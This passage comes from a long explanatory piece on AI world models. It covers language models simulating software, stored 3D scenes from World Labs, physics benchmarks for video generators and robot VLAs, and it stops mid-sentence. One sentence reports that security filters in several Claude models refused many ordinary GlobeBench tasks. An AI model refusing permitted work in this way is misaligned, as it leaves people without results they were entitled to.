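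The study also supports LeCun's opponents in one respect, because a network that processed only text learned to organise scenes more like a vision model than any of the large language models did. This suggests that much of the information is available in text, and that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to extract it.

### Language models as simulators

The most practical test of this view is to use a language model as a simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a model that takes the record of an interaction and the agent's latest action, and predicts what the environment will return. The environment might be a search engine, an Android phone or a computer's command line. If the predictions are good enough, agents can practise on them without running the real software.

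Early results were poor. In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate text games, and it predicted at most about 60% of the non-trivial changes correctly. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 recent models a harder test. Each of its 1,632 tasks gives the model a history of actions and responses from software, games, mathematics or dialogue, followed by one new action. The model has to predict the response, and the researchers compare its prediction with the real program's response.

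GPT-6 Astra came first, with 49.6% of the tasks correct. Grok 4.6 was second with 28.1%, and no model solved 631 of the tasks. How well the models did depended heavily on how far the effects of an action spread:

| What the action changes | Average success, all 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One thing that it names | 27.1% |
| Several things that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one thing that it doesn't name | 5.1% |

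In one game, a player had used up a quota for making items. When the player tried to make another eleven turns later, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted success, which would have been reasonable without the quota. In another task, the outcome depended on a hidden number that had changed 49 times over 720 turns and never appeared in the record. GPT-6 Astra correctly worked out that it was 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, though it applied all the rules correctly to that number.

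In this second example, Grok had the rules right but made a bookkeeping error. Most people would also fail the task without a pencil, and one wrong value makes the whole answer count as wrong. Nearly all the tasks in the bottom row of the table are long audits of this kind, so their length and format may explain the low score as much as the indirect effects do. Saban and colleagues also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the scores of several Claude models whose security filters blocked many tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% overall but about 45% on the tasks it answered, although those may have been easier.

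The best general model can already simulate a good deal of software that it has never run, and its lead is largest on the hardest tasks. On tasks with indirect effects, GPT-6 Astra scored 34%, while the next best model scored 8%. This is what we would expect if a better language model is also a better world model. Models trained specifically for simulation have so far not beaten the best general model. Qwen-AgentWorld, which was built for simulation, came 15th, and the simulator from Patronus AI, the company behind GlobeBench, came 19th.

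However, being half right is not good enough for training agents. GlobeBench tests a single step, but a simulator has to build each prediction on its earlier ones. Even a simulator that was right 90% of the time at each step would get through 20 steps without an error only 12% of the time, if its errors were independent. Saban and colleagues warn that an agent in training will learn to exploit whatever the simulator gets wrong. A language model can sometimes avoid the problem by writing the simulator as code, which then applies the same rules every time. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses a test closer to real use than single-step prediction. It compares an agent's success in two text games with its success in the language model's simulations of them.

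## The case for storing the world explicitly

The language model that overlooked a used-up quota in GlobeBench would have avoided the mistake if it had stored the quota as a number, as an ordinary program does. Because of failures like this, some researchers argue that a network needs a record of what exists, where it is and which rules apply, whether it predicts tokens or frames. They say a person or another program must be able to read and correct that record.

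### A locked door

Popular AI illustrates the difference with a locked door in a video game. A game engine, the software that runs the game, stores the door as an entry in memory with a position and a value such as "locked". That value stays the same until something changes it, even if the player walks away for an hour.

A frame generator such as Genie has to infer again whether a door is locked. Locked and unlocked doors look alike, so the only evidence is in the frames that show the player turning the key. Suppose the player locked the door two minutes ago, the model's memory covers one minute, and 70% of the doors that people tried in the training videos opened. If nothing else in the recent frames indicates that the door is locked, the best available prediction is a 70% chance that it opens, even if the model renders the door flawlessly.

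Popular AI cautions that visible mistakes in Genie 4's scenes don't prove that it lacks an internal map, since too little is public about what its network represents. But even if it has one, a designer can't inspect that map to check the lock.

World Labs' *3D as code* (2026) makes the same case by comparing two ways to sort a million numbers with a language model. The model could write out the sorted list token by token, and would probably make mistakes. Or it could write a sorting program, which people can read, test and run again with the same result. In World Labs' view, generating a world frame by frame is like sorting the list token by token.

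The company prefers to separate three jobs: keeping the state, applying the rules that change it, and drawing what a camera would see. When a single network does all three, a player who kicks a ball and a designer who deletes a wall give it the same kind of input, which in Genie 4 would be a typed sentence. The network has no firm boundary between an event in the world and a change to the world's design, which makes it harder to guarantee consistent physics or an exact replay.

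### How Marble builds a scene

World Labs works on what Fei-Fei Li, the creator of ImageNet, calls spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Its first product, Marble, became generally available in November 2025. According to World Labs' *Marble* (2025), a user can start from text, one or more pictures, a short video or a rough 3D layout. Given a single photo, Marble has to generate everything outside the shot. A tool called Chisel gives more control by letting the user arrange simple boxes and planes and set the style with a text prompt, after which Marble fills in the detail. The user can then edit the scene, enlarge it or join it to others.

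TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models* (2025) noted that the company hadn't disclosed Marble's architecture, so outsiders don't know how the network turns a prompt into a scene. Marble outputs the scene as Gaussian splats, a standard format.

A splat is a semitransparent coloured blob at a fixed place in 3D space, and UploadVR's *Marble Turns An Image Into A WebXR Volumetric Scene In Minutes* puts the number in a scene in the millions. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour, which can vary with the viewing angle. It fades out from its centre along a bell curve, hence "Gaussian". To draw a picture, the computer projects the blobs onto the screen, sorts them by distance and blends them at each pixel from front to back:

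$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of the $i$-th blob from the camera and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. Suppose the line of sight passes through a red blob with opacity 0.6 from a cup, then a brown blob with opacity 0.5 from the table, then an opaque white blob from the wall. Red makes up 60% of the pixel's colour. The remaining 40% is split equally between brown and white, so each makes up 20%. The calculation needs no neural network and runs in a web browser. Because the blobs stay where they are, the cup is still there when the camera turns away and back.

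The cup will also stay in place if somebody pushes it. The blobs record how the cup looks, but not that they belong to one object, or that the object is heavy and can fall. Marble can export a collider mesh, a coarse surface of triangles that a physics engine can use to calculate how a ball would bounce off the table, but the mesh doesn't include the cup's weight. Marble can also add drifting smoke and flowing water to an exported video, though the stored scene remains still. In the strict sense, a world model is a learned transition from one state to the next, and at launch Marble supplied only a state. World Labs described interaction as something for future models.

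The locked door shows how much each kind of system stores:

| | Where the door is | What happens when a robot leans on it | Whether it is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame generator | Inferred from recent frames | Inferred | Inferred |
| Gaussian splats | Stored | Not represented | Not represented |
| Splats with a collider mesh | Stored | A physics engine stops the robot | Not represented |
| Game engine | Stored | Calculated from rules | Stored |

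A persistent 3D scene therefore solves only part of the problem. It keeps a door in place, but someone still has to specify how the door works, such as whether it locks.

### Physics engines and symbols

AI researchers have long wanted to store details such as locks, weights and rules explicitly. Zidan and colleagues trace this ambition to work such as Marvin Minsky's frames of the 1970s, which were symbolic descriptions of familiar situations. A frame for a door might have slots for its position, whether it is open and whether it is locked, each with a default value until an observation replaces it.

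Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks people carry something similar in their heads, closer to a game engine than to a video. In 2013 he and his colleagues Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick showed people towers of blocks and asked whether they would fall. They compared the answers with the predictions of a physics engine that simulated each tower several times, with small random errors in the positions of the blocks. This noisy simulation matched people's judgements better than exact physics did. People and the noisy simulation both tended to predict that a stable tower would fall if it looked precarious.

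蒋 reports that Tenenbaum doubts larger world models alone will reproduce human thought. People reason about causes at several levels, test hypotheses, model what others are thinking, and switch between many models to suit the task. A person outside a locked door might think about how the bolt works, then about who has the key, and video of doors gives little direct information about either.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wants to combine neural networks with symbols, meaning explicit facts and rules that a program can manipulate. In one of his examples, language models that could recite the rules of chess still made illegal moves, while a simple chess program makes none because it stores the board and checks each move against it.

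Othello-GPT weakens this argument because it learned to track a board from lists of moves alone. At its error rate of 0.01% per move, a 60-move game has about a 0.6% chance of containing an illegal move. That is good enough for most purposes, but the network needed millions of training games to reach it. Someone has to write an explicit program, but a correct one needs no training games.

### Programs written by language models

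The main practical objection to symbolic models has always been the labour of writing rules by hand, but language models now write a great deal of code. World Labs predicts that they will eventually write simulation logic that suits a particular world better than today's ready-made engines do. Gemini 4 Argon's rubbish bin in MuJoCo was a step in this direction.

Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the approach on board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). It works as follows:

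1. A language model reads the rules of a game in plain language, along with records of some games.
2. It writes a Python program that stores the position, lists the legal moves, applies a move and detects the end of the game.
3. The researchers run the program on the recorded games. If its output differs from what happened, the language model revises the code.
4. A conventional search algorithm uses the finished program to look ahead and choose moves.

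The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of ten games. The researchers invented four of the games, so the language model couldn't have learned them from the internet. Five of the ten games involved hidden information, such as another player's cards, and for these the language model also wrote code to estimate what was hidden.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and the comparison combines two advantages, exact rules and a search that tries many sequences of moves. They are hard to separate because such a search needs a simulator that is fast and rarely wrong. Code also makes errors easier to repair. If the program lets a player through a locked door, it does so every time, and a programmer or a language model can find the faulty line. A language model that simulates the game in its own tokens may handle the door correctly on one turn and incorrectly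 on the next.

However, a kitchen doesn't come with written rules the way a game does. A language model can write code for a lock because people have described how locks work. To simulate a particular door, it would also need data on how stiff the hinge is and whether the frame has swollen in the damp.

### What a stored world leaves out

Supporters of learned generators reply that the list of things to store never ends. A programmer might include a cup's position, weight and friction but forget the wet ring underneath it, which changes how it slides. Cloth folds, liquids splash and people in a crowd react to one another, so each would need many variables and rules. Video at least shows how these look and move, including details that nobody thought to specify.

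Li accepts much of this in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), although she considers simulation the most important function of a world model. She points out that 3D data with physical properties attached is far scarcer than internet video, and that simulating solids, fluids and cloth together takes orders of magnitude more computation than simulating one kind of material. Generated geometry can also look right but be wrong, for instance if a surface passes through itself or the scale is off. A kitchen generated at twice its real size looks the same in a photograph taken from twice as far away. But a cup would take 0.55 seconds instead of 0.39 to fall from its table, so a robot that practised catching the cup there would learn the wrong timing.

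The other reply is that learned generators keep improving as they get more data and computing power. World Labs itself made this argument in *RTFM* (2025), which introduced a model that generates new views of a scene without building an explicit 3D representation. The company wrote that traditional graphics "do not trivially scale to more data and compute", while RTFM learned reflections and shadows from its training videos.

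Memory can improve too. *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes forget scenes even though the old frames are still in memory. The model labels each frame with its position in time. When a session runs longer than those in training, the labels fall outside the range the model has learned to use, and it struggles to retrieve the right frame. According to NVIDIA's *WorldTrace*, the paper's remedy made revisited scenes 32.6% more similar to the originals than a sliding window of recent frames did, without retraining or extra memory.

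This undercuts the claim that a frame generator must forget what is out of sight. But remembering the world as frames still takes far more memory than storing it explicitly, where one bit can record whether a door is locked. World Labs estimated that with standard methods, an interactive 4K video would need more than 100,000 tokens per second, and that an hour of consistent interaction would require a memory of well over 100 million tokens.

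### Joining a stored scene to a learned renderer

Hybrid systems store what has to stay the same and use a neural network to generate the scene's appearance. For example, World Labs combined Marble, which created a scene from one image, with RTFM, which rendered it with realistic reflections.

World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a newer model that handles text, images, video and 3D in one network. Every image in the model's memory has a position in space, and the model can produce new views and explicit 3D output. In one demonstration, it generated an aerial view from a ground-level photo of a garden. The garden was accurate, but the model had invented the buildings around it. Adding a second photo corrected the cottage, and adding a third corrected the main house. A consistent scene isn't necessarily accurate, because the model can preserve an invented building as faithfully as a real one.

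These scenes still don't change by themselves. Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixel Histories*, addressed this with PERSIST, a model whose stored 3D world evolves. They trained it on 460 hours of play in Luanti, an open-source game similar to Minecraft, in which the world consists of small cubes, or voxels, with labels such as water or stone. For each new frame, PERSIST does the following:

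1. One network predicts how the voxels around the player will change, given the player's action and the recent past.
2. A second network predicts where the camera will be and which way it will point.
3. A fixed geometric calculation finds which voxels the camera can see and how far away they are.
4. A third network draws the frame from that information, adding texture and light.

Things can therefore happen out of sight. In one example, a cave filled with water while the player was looking elsewhere, and the water later flowed onto the player. In another, the player walked backwards into a tree. The researchers could also pause the world, plant trees in it and then resume it.

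PERSIST and Oasis, a model that uses only a sliding window of recent frames, were trained on the same recorded play. Over 600 frames, or 25 seconds, PERSIST had a Fréchet Video Distance of 148 and Oasis had one of 875. This measure compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and lower scores are better. People also preferred PERSIST's videos, but rated them only 2.6 out of 5 overall.

The comparison favours PERSIST in one respect, because it was trained on the game's true 3D contents and Oasis wasn't. Real kitchens have no labelled voxels, so Garcin and colleagues suggest using other AI models to estimate them from video. PERSIST also doesn't run in real time, and it stores only a cube around the player, 48 voxels along each edge. A locked door would stay locked only while inside that cube, and only if the labels distinguished locked doors from unlocked ones.

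### World Labs and its rivals in late 2026

World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026 from investors including the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia (World Labs, 2026). In July it bought SceniX, a company that simulates environments for robots. TMTPost's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* links the purchase to the argument that pure video models are not physically and spatially consistent enough to give robots useful feedback.

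In September, AMD agreed to buy World Labs. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives the price as $8.2 billion. Li is to become AMD's chief scientist. World Labs (2026) expected the sale to close by the end of the year if regulators approved it.

According to World Labs, Atlas came out on November 12 with tools for building scenes, changing their lighting and converting splats into meshes for games. A week earlier, the company had released a demo that streams Atlas's frames to a browser at up to 15 per second. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) acknowledges that this requires a powerful cloud server and costs more than drawing a stored scene on the user's machine.

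World Labs' competitors also mix the approaches. Nvidia sells Omniverse, a platform for simulating factories and warehouses, while its researchers work on better memory for frame generators. In Google DeepMind's Genie 4, Gemini's written plan for each event is a small piece of explicit state, although it doesn't specify the exact position of anything in the scene.

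## Do video-trained models learn physics or only how it looks?

Hassabis argues that a system able to generate a realistic world must have captured much of how the world works. That depends on what counts as realistic. A video of a cup taking 0.6 seconds to fall from a 75-centimetre table would look realistic to most people, although a real cup takes 0.39 seconds.

Researchers hold video models to three standards, and a model can meet one of them while failing the others:

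- Visual plausibility means that nothing looks impossible. The cup falls, and it doesn't float or sink into the table.
- Physical accuracy means that the video matches what would really happen. The cup lands after 0.39 seconds, in the right place.
- Correct response to an intervention means that the outcome changes as it should when someone changes the conditions. On the Moon, the same fall would take 0.96 seconds.

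Planning depends most on the last of these.

*WorldModelBench* (2025) is a plausibility test that gives a video one point for each of five rules it doesn't visibly break. Objects shouldn't move without a force, deform oddly, pass through one another or float, and liquids shouldn't flow unnaturally. The cup that took 0.6 seconds to fall would get all five points.

### Impossible events

IntPhys 2, which Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, borrows its method from research on infants, who look longer at events that shouldn't happen. It uses matched sets of computer-generated videos, some possible and some not. In an impossible video, an object might vanish behind a screen, change shape, jump from one place to another or pass through something solid. A video predictor passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible version, and a chatbot passes if it correctly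 identifies the possible one.

People were right nearly every time, while most of the models in the first round scored close to 50%, no better than guessing. Pascale Fung reported a lead for JEPA models on this test. It covers only gross violations of physics, so even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a model knows how fast a cup falls.

### Filmed experiments

Physics-IQ tests video models against real recordings. Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets, twice from each of three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model gets a description of the experiment and either the first three seconds or just the frame at the three-second mark, and must generate the remaining five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how much things move, and on how closely the pixels match the recording.

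Each experiment has two takes, and the maximum score of 100 means that the generated video differs from the first take no more than the second take does. There is no human baseline because people can't easily produce five seconds of video that could be scored the same way.

In the first results, from 2025, Google's VideoPoet scored highest with 29.5, having been given several frames to start from. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism and physical understanding were largely unrelated.

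In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. In one test, a rubber duck sits on a table. Wan 2.2, an open video model, generated a hand that reached in and interacted with the duck. This breaks no law of physics, but it counts as an error because it didn't happen in the real video. The new prompt specifies that the scene contains only the setup and actions described.

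The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. They then tested six models that start from a single picture:

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
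| P-Video | 23.8 | 25.3 |

These scores aren't comparable with the first ones because the scoring has changed. Under the old rules and prompts, the best of the six got 35.4, so progress since VideoPoet looks modest.

But the scores also depend on things other than physics. When Rädsch and colleagues ran Sora 2 once in October 2025, it scored 42.8 under the old rules. Later runs with the same prompts averaged 12.7. It is unclear what changed in OpenAI's service, but the model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge of physics. Unwanted camera movement caused part of the drop, and prompts that reduced it raised the score to 25.3.

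A single picture also can't show some information, such as how fast a ball is rolling. MAGI-1, a model from 2025, scored about 30 when given one picture and 56 when given the preceding video. Some of the gap between the models and the ceiling therefore comes from the test. A score in the 30s doesn't mean a model knows a third of physics, though it is still far from what a robot would need.

### Kang's coloured balls

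Neither benchmark can distinguish a model that has learned a law from one that remembers similar videos, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, solved this problem by making their own training videos. A simulator produced clips of coloured balls that rolled at a constant speed, collided without losing energy, or fell in a curve after being thrown horizontally. The team trained video generators with 22 million to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips.

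In the tests, a model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers compared the ball's speed in the generated frames with its speed in the simulator.

For a ball moving at constant speed, the smallest model trained on the least data had an average error of 0.022 at speeds within the training range. The largest model trained on the most data reduced this to 0.012, and the measuring method alone accounts for 0.010. Outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data didn't reliably reduce the error at these speeds. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 clips to 300,000 and then to 3 million.

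In further experiments, the models tended to reproduce motion resembling their training examples instead of applying a law. Kang and colleagues trained a model on videos of balls that were either slow (speeds of 1 to 1.25) or fast (3.75 to 4). When shown a ball at a speed in between, the model tended to generate a video in which the ball sped up or slowed down until it resembled one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the groups, the model predicted the motion at in-between speeds correctly. In collisions too, models did well on combinations of speeds that lay between training examples and badly on those beyond them.

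Another model trained only on clips of fast balls, including mirrored clips, so the balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball rolling to the right, the model sometimes made it reverse direction. A slow ball's position changes little from frame to frame, so the closest match in the training data may have been a clip of a ball moving left.

When the models matched a new case to their training examples, colour mattered most, then size, then speed, and shape mattered least. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model that was shown a blue ball turned it into a blue square, and there were no exceptions in 1,400 tests of this kind. For physics this order is nearly the wrong way round, since the colour of a ball has no effect on how it rolls. LeCun's models don't generate pixels but have a similar weakness, as the collapse of LeWorldModel on a new background colour showed.

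Scale helped with new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, each scene contained four of eight object types, which allows 70 combinations. Kang and colleagues trained models on some of these combinations and tested them on ten others. People judged 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when the training data included six combinations, and 10% when it included 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, the figure was 24%. The variety of the training data seems to matter more here than the number of clips.

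Defenders of video models have two good replies. First, these networks were tiny and had seen only simple shapes, whereas a commercial video generator has seen objects move at almost every everyday speed, so far more of what users ask for falls within its training range. Second, every ball in the training data moved at a speed within a set range, so "balls move at these speeds" was a good rule to learn. But the three starting frames showed a ball moving at a speed outside that range, and the model changed the ball's speed instead of keeping it constant.

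Developers can also teach the laws more directly. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) trains video models further with rewards for motion that obeys Newton's laws, then tests them on conditions just beyond the training range, such as ramps of 45 to 60 degrees after training on 15 to 45. The improvement carried over to these harder cases. This suggests that the networks can represent such laws, but it doesn't overturn the result of Kang and colleagues, because they tested whether a model learns the laws from video alone, and here the reward supplied them.

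### Asking for the Moon's gravity

The 2026 work closest to Kang's tests large, ready-made models instead. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a book that slides into a can and may tip it onto a shelf. They changed gravity, friction or starting speed while holding the rest fixed. Ten models received the first frame and a prompt with the physical values, and generated 4,000 videos in total.

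To find out what gravity a generated video implies, the researchers run the same scene in a simulator many times with different values and pick the value whose motion fits best. They have to know the other conditions, since one motion can have several explanations. An object sliding across a level surface slows down at a rate of

$$a = \mu g,$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. A cup with a friction coefficient of 0.1 on Earth slows down at the same rate as one with a coefficient of about 0.6 on the Moon.

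On physically correct videos, the method recovered gravity to within 3.6%, friction to within 1.4% and speed to within 1.1%. Errors in even the best models' videos were more than ten times as large. MiniMax-H3 was the most accurate on gravity, but in one video whose prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, the motion matched 11.8. At that rate, the cup would fall from the 75-centimetre table in 0.36 seconds, slightly faster than on Earth.

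Besides getting the value of gravity wrong, the models mostly failed to make objects fall faster when the prompt specified stronger gravity. Li and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the gravity in the prompt and the gravity in the video, which would be high if the two increased together. It was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, against 0.77 for correct videos. This also weakens the explanation that the models generate everything in slow motion, because a constant slowdown would make every value too low without changing their order.

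The other half of the benchmark tests outcomes. It pairs two conditions on either side of a tipping point, such as a slow book that leaves the can standing and a fast one that knocks it over. A model gets credit only if both videos are right, which makes the test much harder to pass by habit. A model that always tipped the can, whatever the book's speed, would get half of the single videos right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

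| Model | Single videos near the tipping point | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 67.0–69.6% | 18.7–23.1% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | – | 30.7–42.1% |
| PhysRVG | – | 0% |

The ranges cover two ways of writing the prompt. MiniMax-H3 had the best score on single videos near the tipping point but did no better than chance on pairs. These prompts described the expected outcome. One model, PhysAlign, left the can on the table at both speeds, although its prompt included the fast book tipping it.

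The pair scores are probably too low. Software judged the outcomes, and when it gave a verdict, it agreed with human judges 79% of the time. If its errors were independent and just as common on perfect videos, a flawless model would score only about 62% on pairs. Compared with that, Wan's 42% is fairly respectable, but MiniMax-H3's score is not.

Ordinary measures of video quality do not capture any of this. A still video made by repeating the first frame beat all ten models on three standard measures of similarity to the correct video. Among the ten, PhysRVG scored best on two of these measures, largely because almost nothing moved in its videos, yet it had the largest error on gravity.

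The strongest objection to the study is that it tests whether a model can interpret written values as well as whether it has learned physics. Captions in training data seldom give a friction coefficient, so a model may have learned how things slide on ice and on carpet without connecting either to "0.05" or "0.6". The follow-up experiments partly support this. When Li and colleagues trained a model further on 72,000 simulated videos labeled with the values, its errors fell, even on kinds of interaction excluded from the training data. The gains also carried over to real videos. Errors fell again when they continued training with a component that feeds the numbers in directly. Part of the failure therefore comes from not having learned how the numbers relate to motion, which the right training data can correct. The objection does not apply to Kang's experiments with balls, because the speed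 was visible in the starting frames.

### Veo 3 and its mazes

The most optimistic evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues gave the video generator Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, with no training for the task, and checked whether the resulting video contained the solution. Across 18,384 videos, Veo 3 outlined objects, completed symmetrical patterns, moved a marker through mazes, and generated scenes in which some things floated and others sank. They compare this with the way language models grew from single-purpose tools into general ones. Three of the researchers, Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos, also worked on Physics-IQ, whose findings were pessimistic.

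Veo 3 solved 78% of the small mazes when given ten attempts at each. If every maze was equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per attempt would be enough to produce that result. Ten attempts are a fair way to test whether a model has an ability at all, but a robot usually can't tell which of ten predicted futures is the right one.

It is also unclear whether the video model found the solutions itself. Veo's public service includes a language model that rewrites the user's prompt, and Wiedemer and colleagues treated the two as one system. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve several of the main tasks from the picture, so the language model is unlikely to have produced all the solutions by itself. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for physics. When a prompt mentions a falling apple and the apple falls, nobody can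 tell whether the model worked out the fall from the scene or just followed the text.

Ziyu Guo and colleagues replied to the Veo study later in 2025 with a benchmark, MME-CoF. They found Veo 3 promising over short stretches, where it kept objects and local movement consistent, but weak on long chains of cause and effect and on strict geometry. They concluded that it could not yet reason reliably by itself.

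Some of the praise for Veo 3 is also less rigorous than it sounds. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says Veo 3's videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs respect gravity and conserve momentum. A viewer can't check either by eye, and the ball's momentum should change at each bounce because the stair pushes on it.

### What is known about Genie 4

Popular AI points out that Google DeepMind launched Genie 4 without a reproducible physics benchmark. The available evidence is therefore the company's own list of limitations and what people have noticed in the model's clips.

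Google DeepMind says objects in Genie 4 are more likely to drift or fail to persist after several complicated typed changes and as the user moves around. The company says accurately simulating interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment is an unsolved research problem. Genie 4 also can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy. How long a scene holds together is unclear. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge for a maximum of two minutes, while Google DeepMind's figure is around one minute.

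Viewers on the forum Hacker News went through the launch footage and reported several errors, which Popular AI collected:

- A second castle appears in a dragon scene as the camera moves.
- A castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds.
- A motorcyclist in Hong Kong who starts without a helmet later has one.

These are informal observations of a few clips, not a controlled count, but anyone can check them against the video. The helmet is the strongest example, because Google specified in its published prompt that the driver wears none and his passenger does. The model may have copied the helmet from one rider to the other. In all three cases, the model failed to keep track of what was in the scene. An explicit 3D record would largely prevent such errors, and they are little evidence of how well the model handles forces or gravity.

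The clips can't settle the question of physics in the other direction either. Google DeepMind says it shortened the sequences. It also prompted for slow-motion droplets in its video of a bursting watermelon, and nobody can measure gravity in a video without knowing how much it has been slowed. At a quarter of normal speed, for example, gravity appears a sixteenth as strong as it really is.

Genie 4 is even harder to interpret because Gemini, a language model, plans the steps of an event. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a kitchen fire, in which smoke should appear, then the sprinklers should start, then people should react. If these happen in the right order, the reason may be Gemini's planning rather than physics learned from video.

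### From generating to understanding

The best argument for Hassabis's inference is that no video model could store a separate clip for every scene it generates, so it must have learned regularities that apply across scenes. In Kang's second simulator, the model handled most combinations it had never seen, which supports this. People's grasp of physics is also approximate. Tenenbaum's block-tower experiment suggests that they run a rough simulation, and a tennis player doesn't need to know the value of $g$. If an approximate feel for ordinary conditions counts as understanding in people, it is hard to deny that a network has understanding just because its predictions are inexact.

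The best argument that video-trained models learn only how physics looks is that they don't adjust to new conditions as people do, even though people's understanding is also rough. Few people could calculate a fall on the Moon, but most would expect it to be slow. The models in PhysResponse failed to make even that rough adjustment, and Kang's models changed a ball's speed in mid-roll for no physical reason. A system that had learned only how movement usually looks would behave this way, doing well where its training data is dense and returning to familiar motion elsewhere.

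On present evidence, video models have learned a lot about ordinary motion, but they connect it poorly to the conditions that cause it. This limits what they can currently add to a language model. Any leading chatbot can work out that the cup takes 0.96 seconds to fall on the Moon, but a video model given that number may not generate a fall that lasts that long.

A better test would put everything that matters in the starting picture, so that the model has no speeds to read from the text and no outcome to copy. Suppose a marble is about to roll down a small ramp that levels out at the edge of a 75-centimetre table, with a shallow dish on the floor beyond. If the marble rolls without slipping, it lands at a distance of

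$$R = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{7}\,hH}$$

from the table, where $h$ is its starting height on the ramp and $H$ is the height of the table. Gravity cancels out, and so does the marble's weight. The tester generates videos from four pictures:

| Starting height | Distance to dish | Marble | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 46 cm | White | Lands in the dish |
| 5 cm | 46 cm | White | Falls 13 cm short |
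| 5 cm | 33 cm | White | Lands in the dish |
| 10 cm | 46 cm | Red | Lands in the dish |

A model passes only if it gets all four right, over many runs. Guessing by coin flip would get all four right about 6% of the time. A model that had learned from trick-shot videos that marbles always land in dishes would fail on the second picture, and a model that matched by colour might fail on the fourth. Adding the Moon's gravity to the prompt would separately test whether the model connects text with motion. The marble should land in the same place but take about two and a half times as long to fall from the table.

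A model could pass this test because it had learned a physical law or because it had seen enough ramps to interpolate between them. To tell which, the tester would need to use starting heights and distances outside the training range, as in Kang's experiment, but only the developers of a commercial model know that range.

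## Robots built on language models and robots built on video models

Video models may predict everyday motion well enough for robotics, since robots mostly do ordinary tasks, such as picking up cups from tables, and rarely have to predict something like a fall on the Moon. Robotics also offers the most direct comparison between learning from text and learning from video, because engineers now build robot policies from both language models and video models. They take a network trained on internet data, train it further on recordings of robots at work, and test what the robot can do.

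One family of robot models, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), is built from vision-language models, which are language models that also take in images. The other family, called world-action models, is built from video generators and predicts future images and the robot's actions together.

### From words to movements

*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current wave of vision-language-action models (VLAs) to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a language model that accepts images and trained it to generate robot actions directly. Lee compares this with the release of GPT-3, the 2020 model that could do a wide range of language tasks without separate training for each.

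Engineers build a VLA from a pretrained vision-language model, demonstrations and an output head. The pretrained model already connects the word "cup" with pictures of cups. The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The output head is the part of the network that produces the movement, and it has two common designs.

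In one design, the language model generates action tokens. Suppose a gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right at each step, and the designers divide that range into 256 tokens. Each token then stands for a band about 0.4 mm wide, and the model controls the robot the same way it generates text, by predicting the next token.

The other design generates continuous motion, often by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in Genie 2. Training mixes a real action $a_1$ with random noise $a_0$:

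$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,a_0 + \tau\,a_1$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from noise to action, $a_1 - a_0$. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in a few small steps. Sampling actions this way helps when more than one action would work. If a vase stands in front of the cup, and half the demonstrators reached around it to the left and half to the right, flow matching samples one of the two routes, whereas the average of their movements would hit the vase.

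Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, write the training objective for a VLA as

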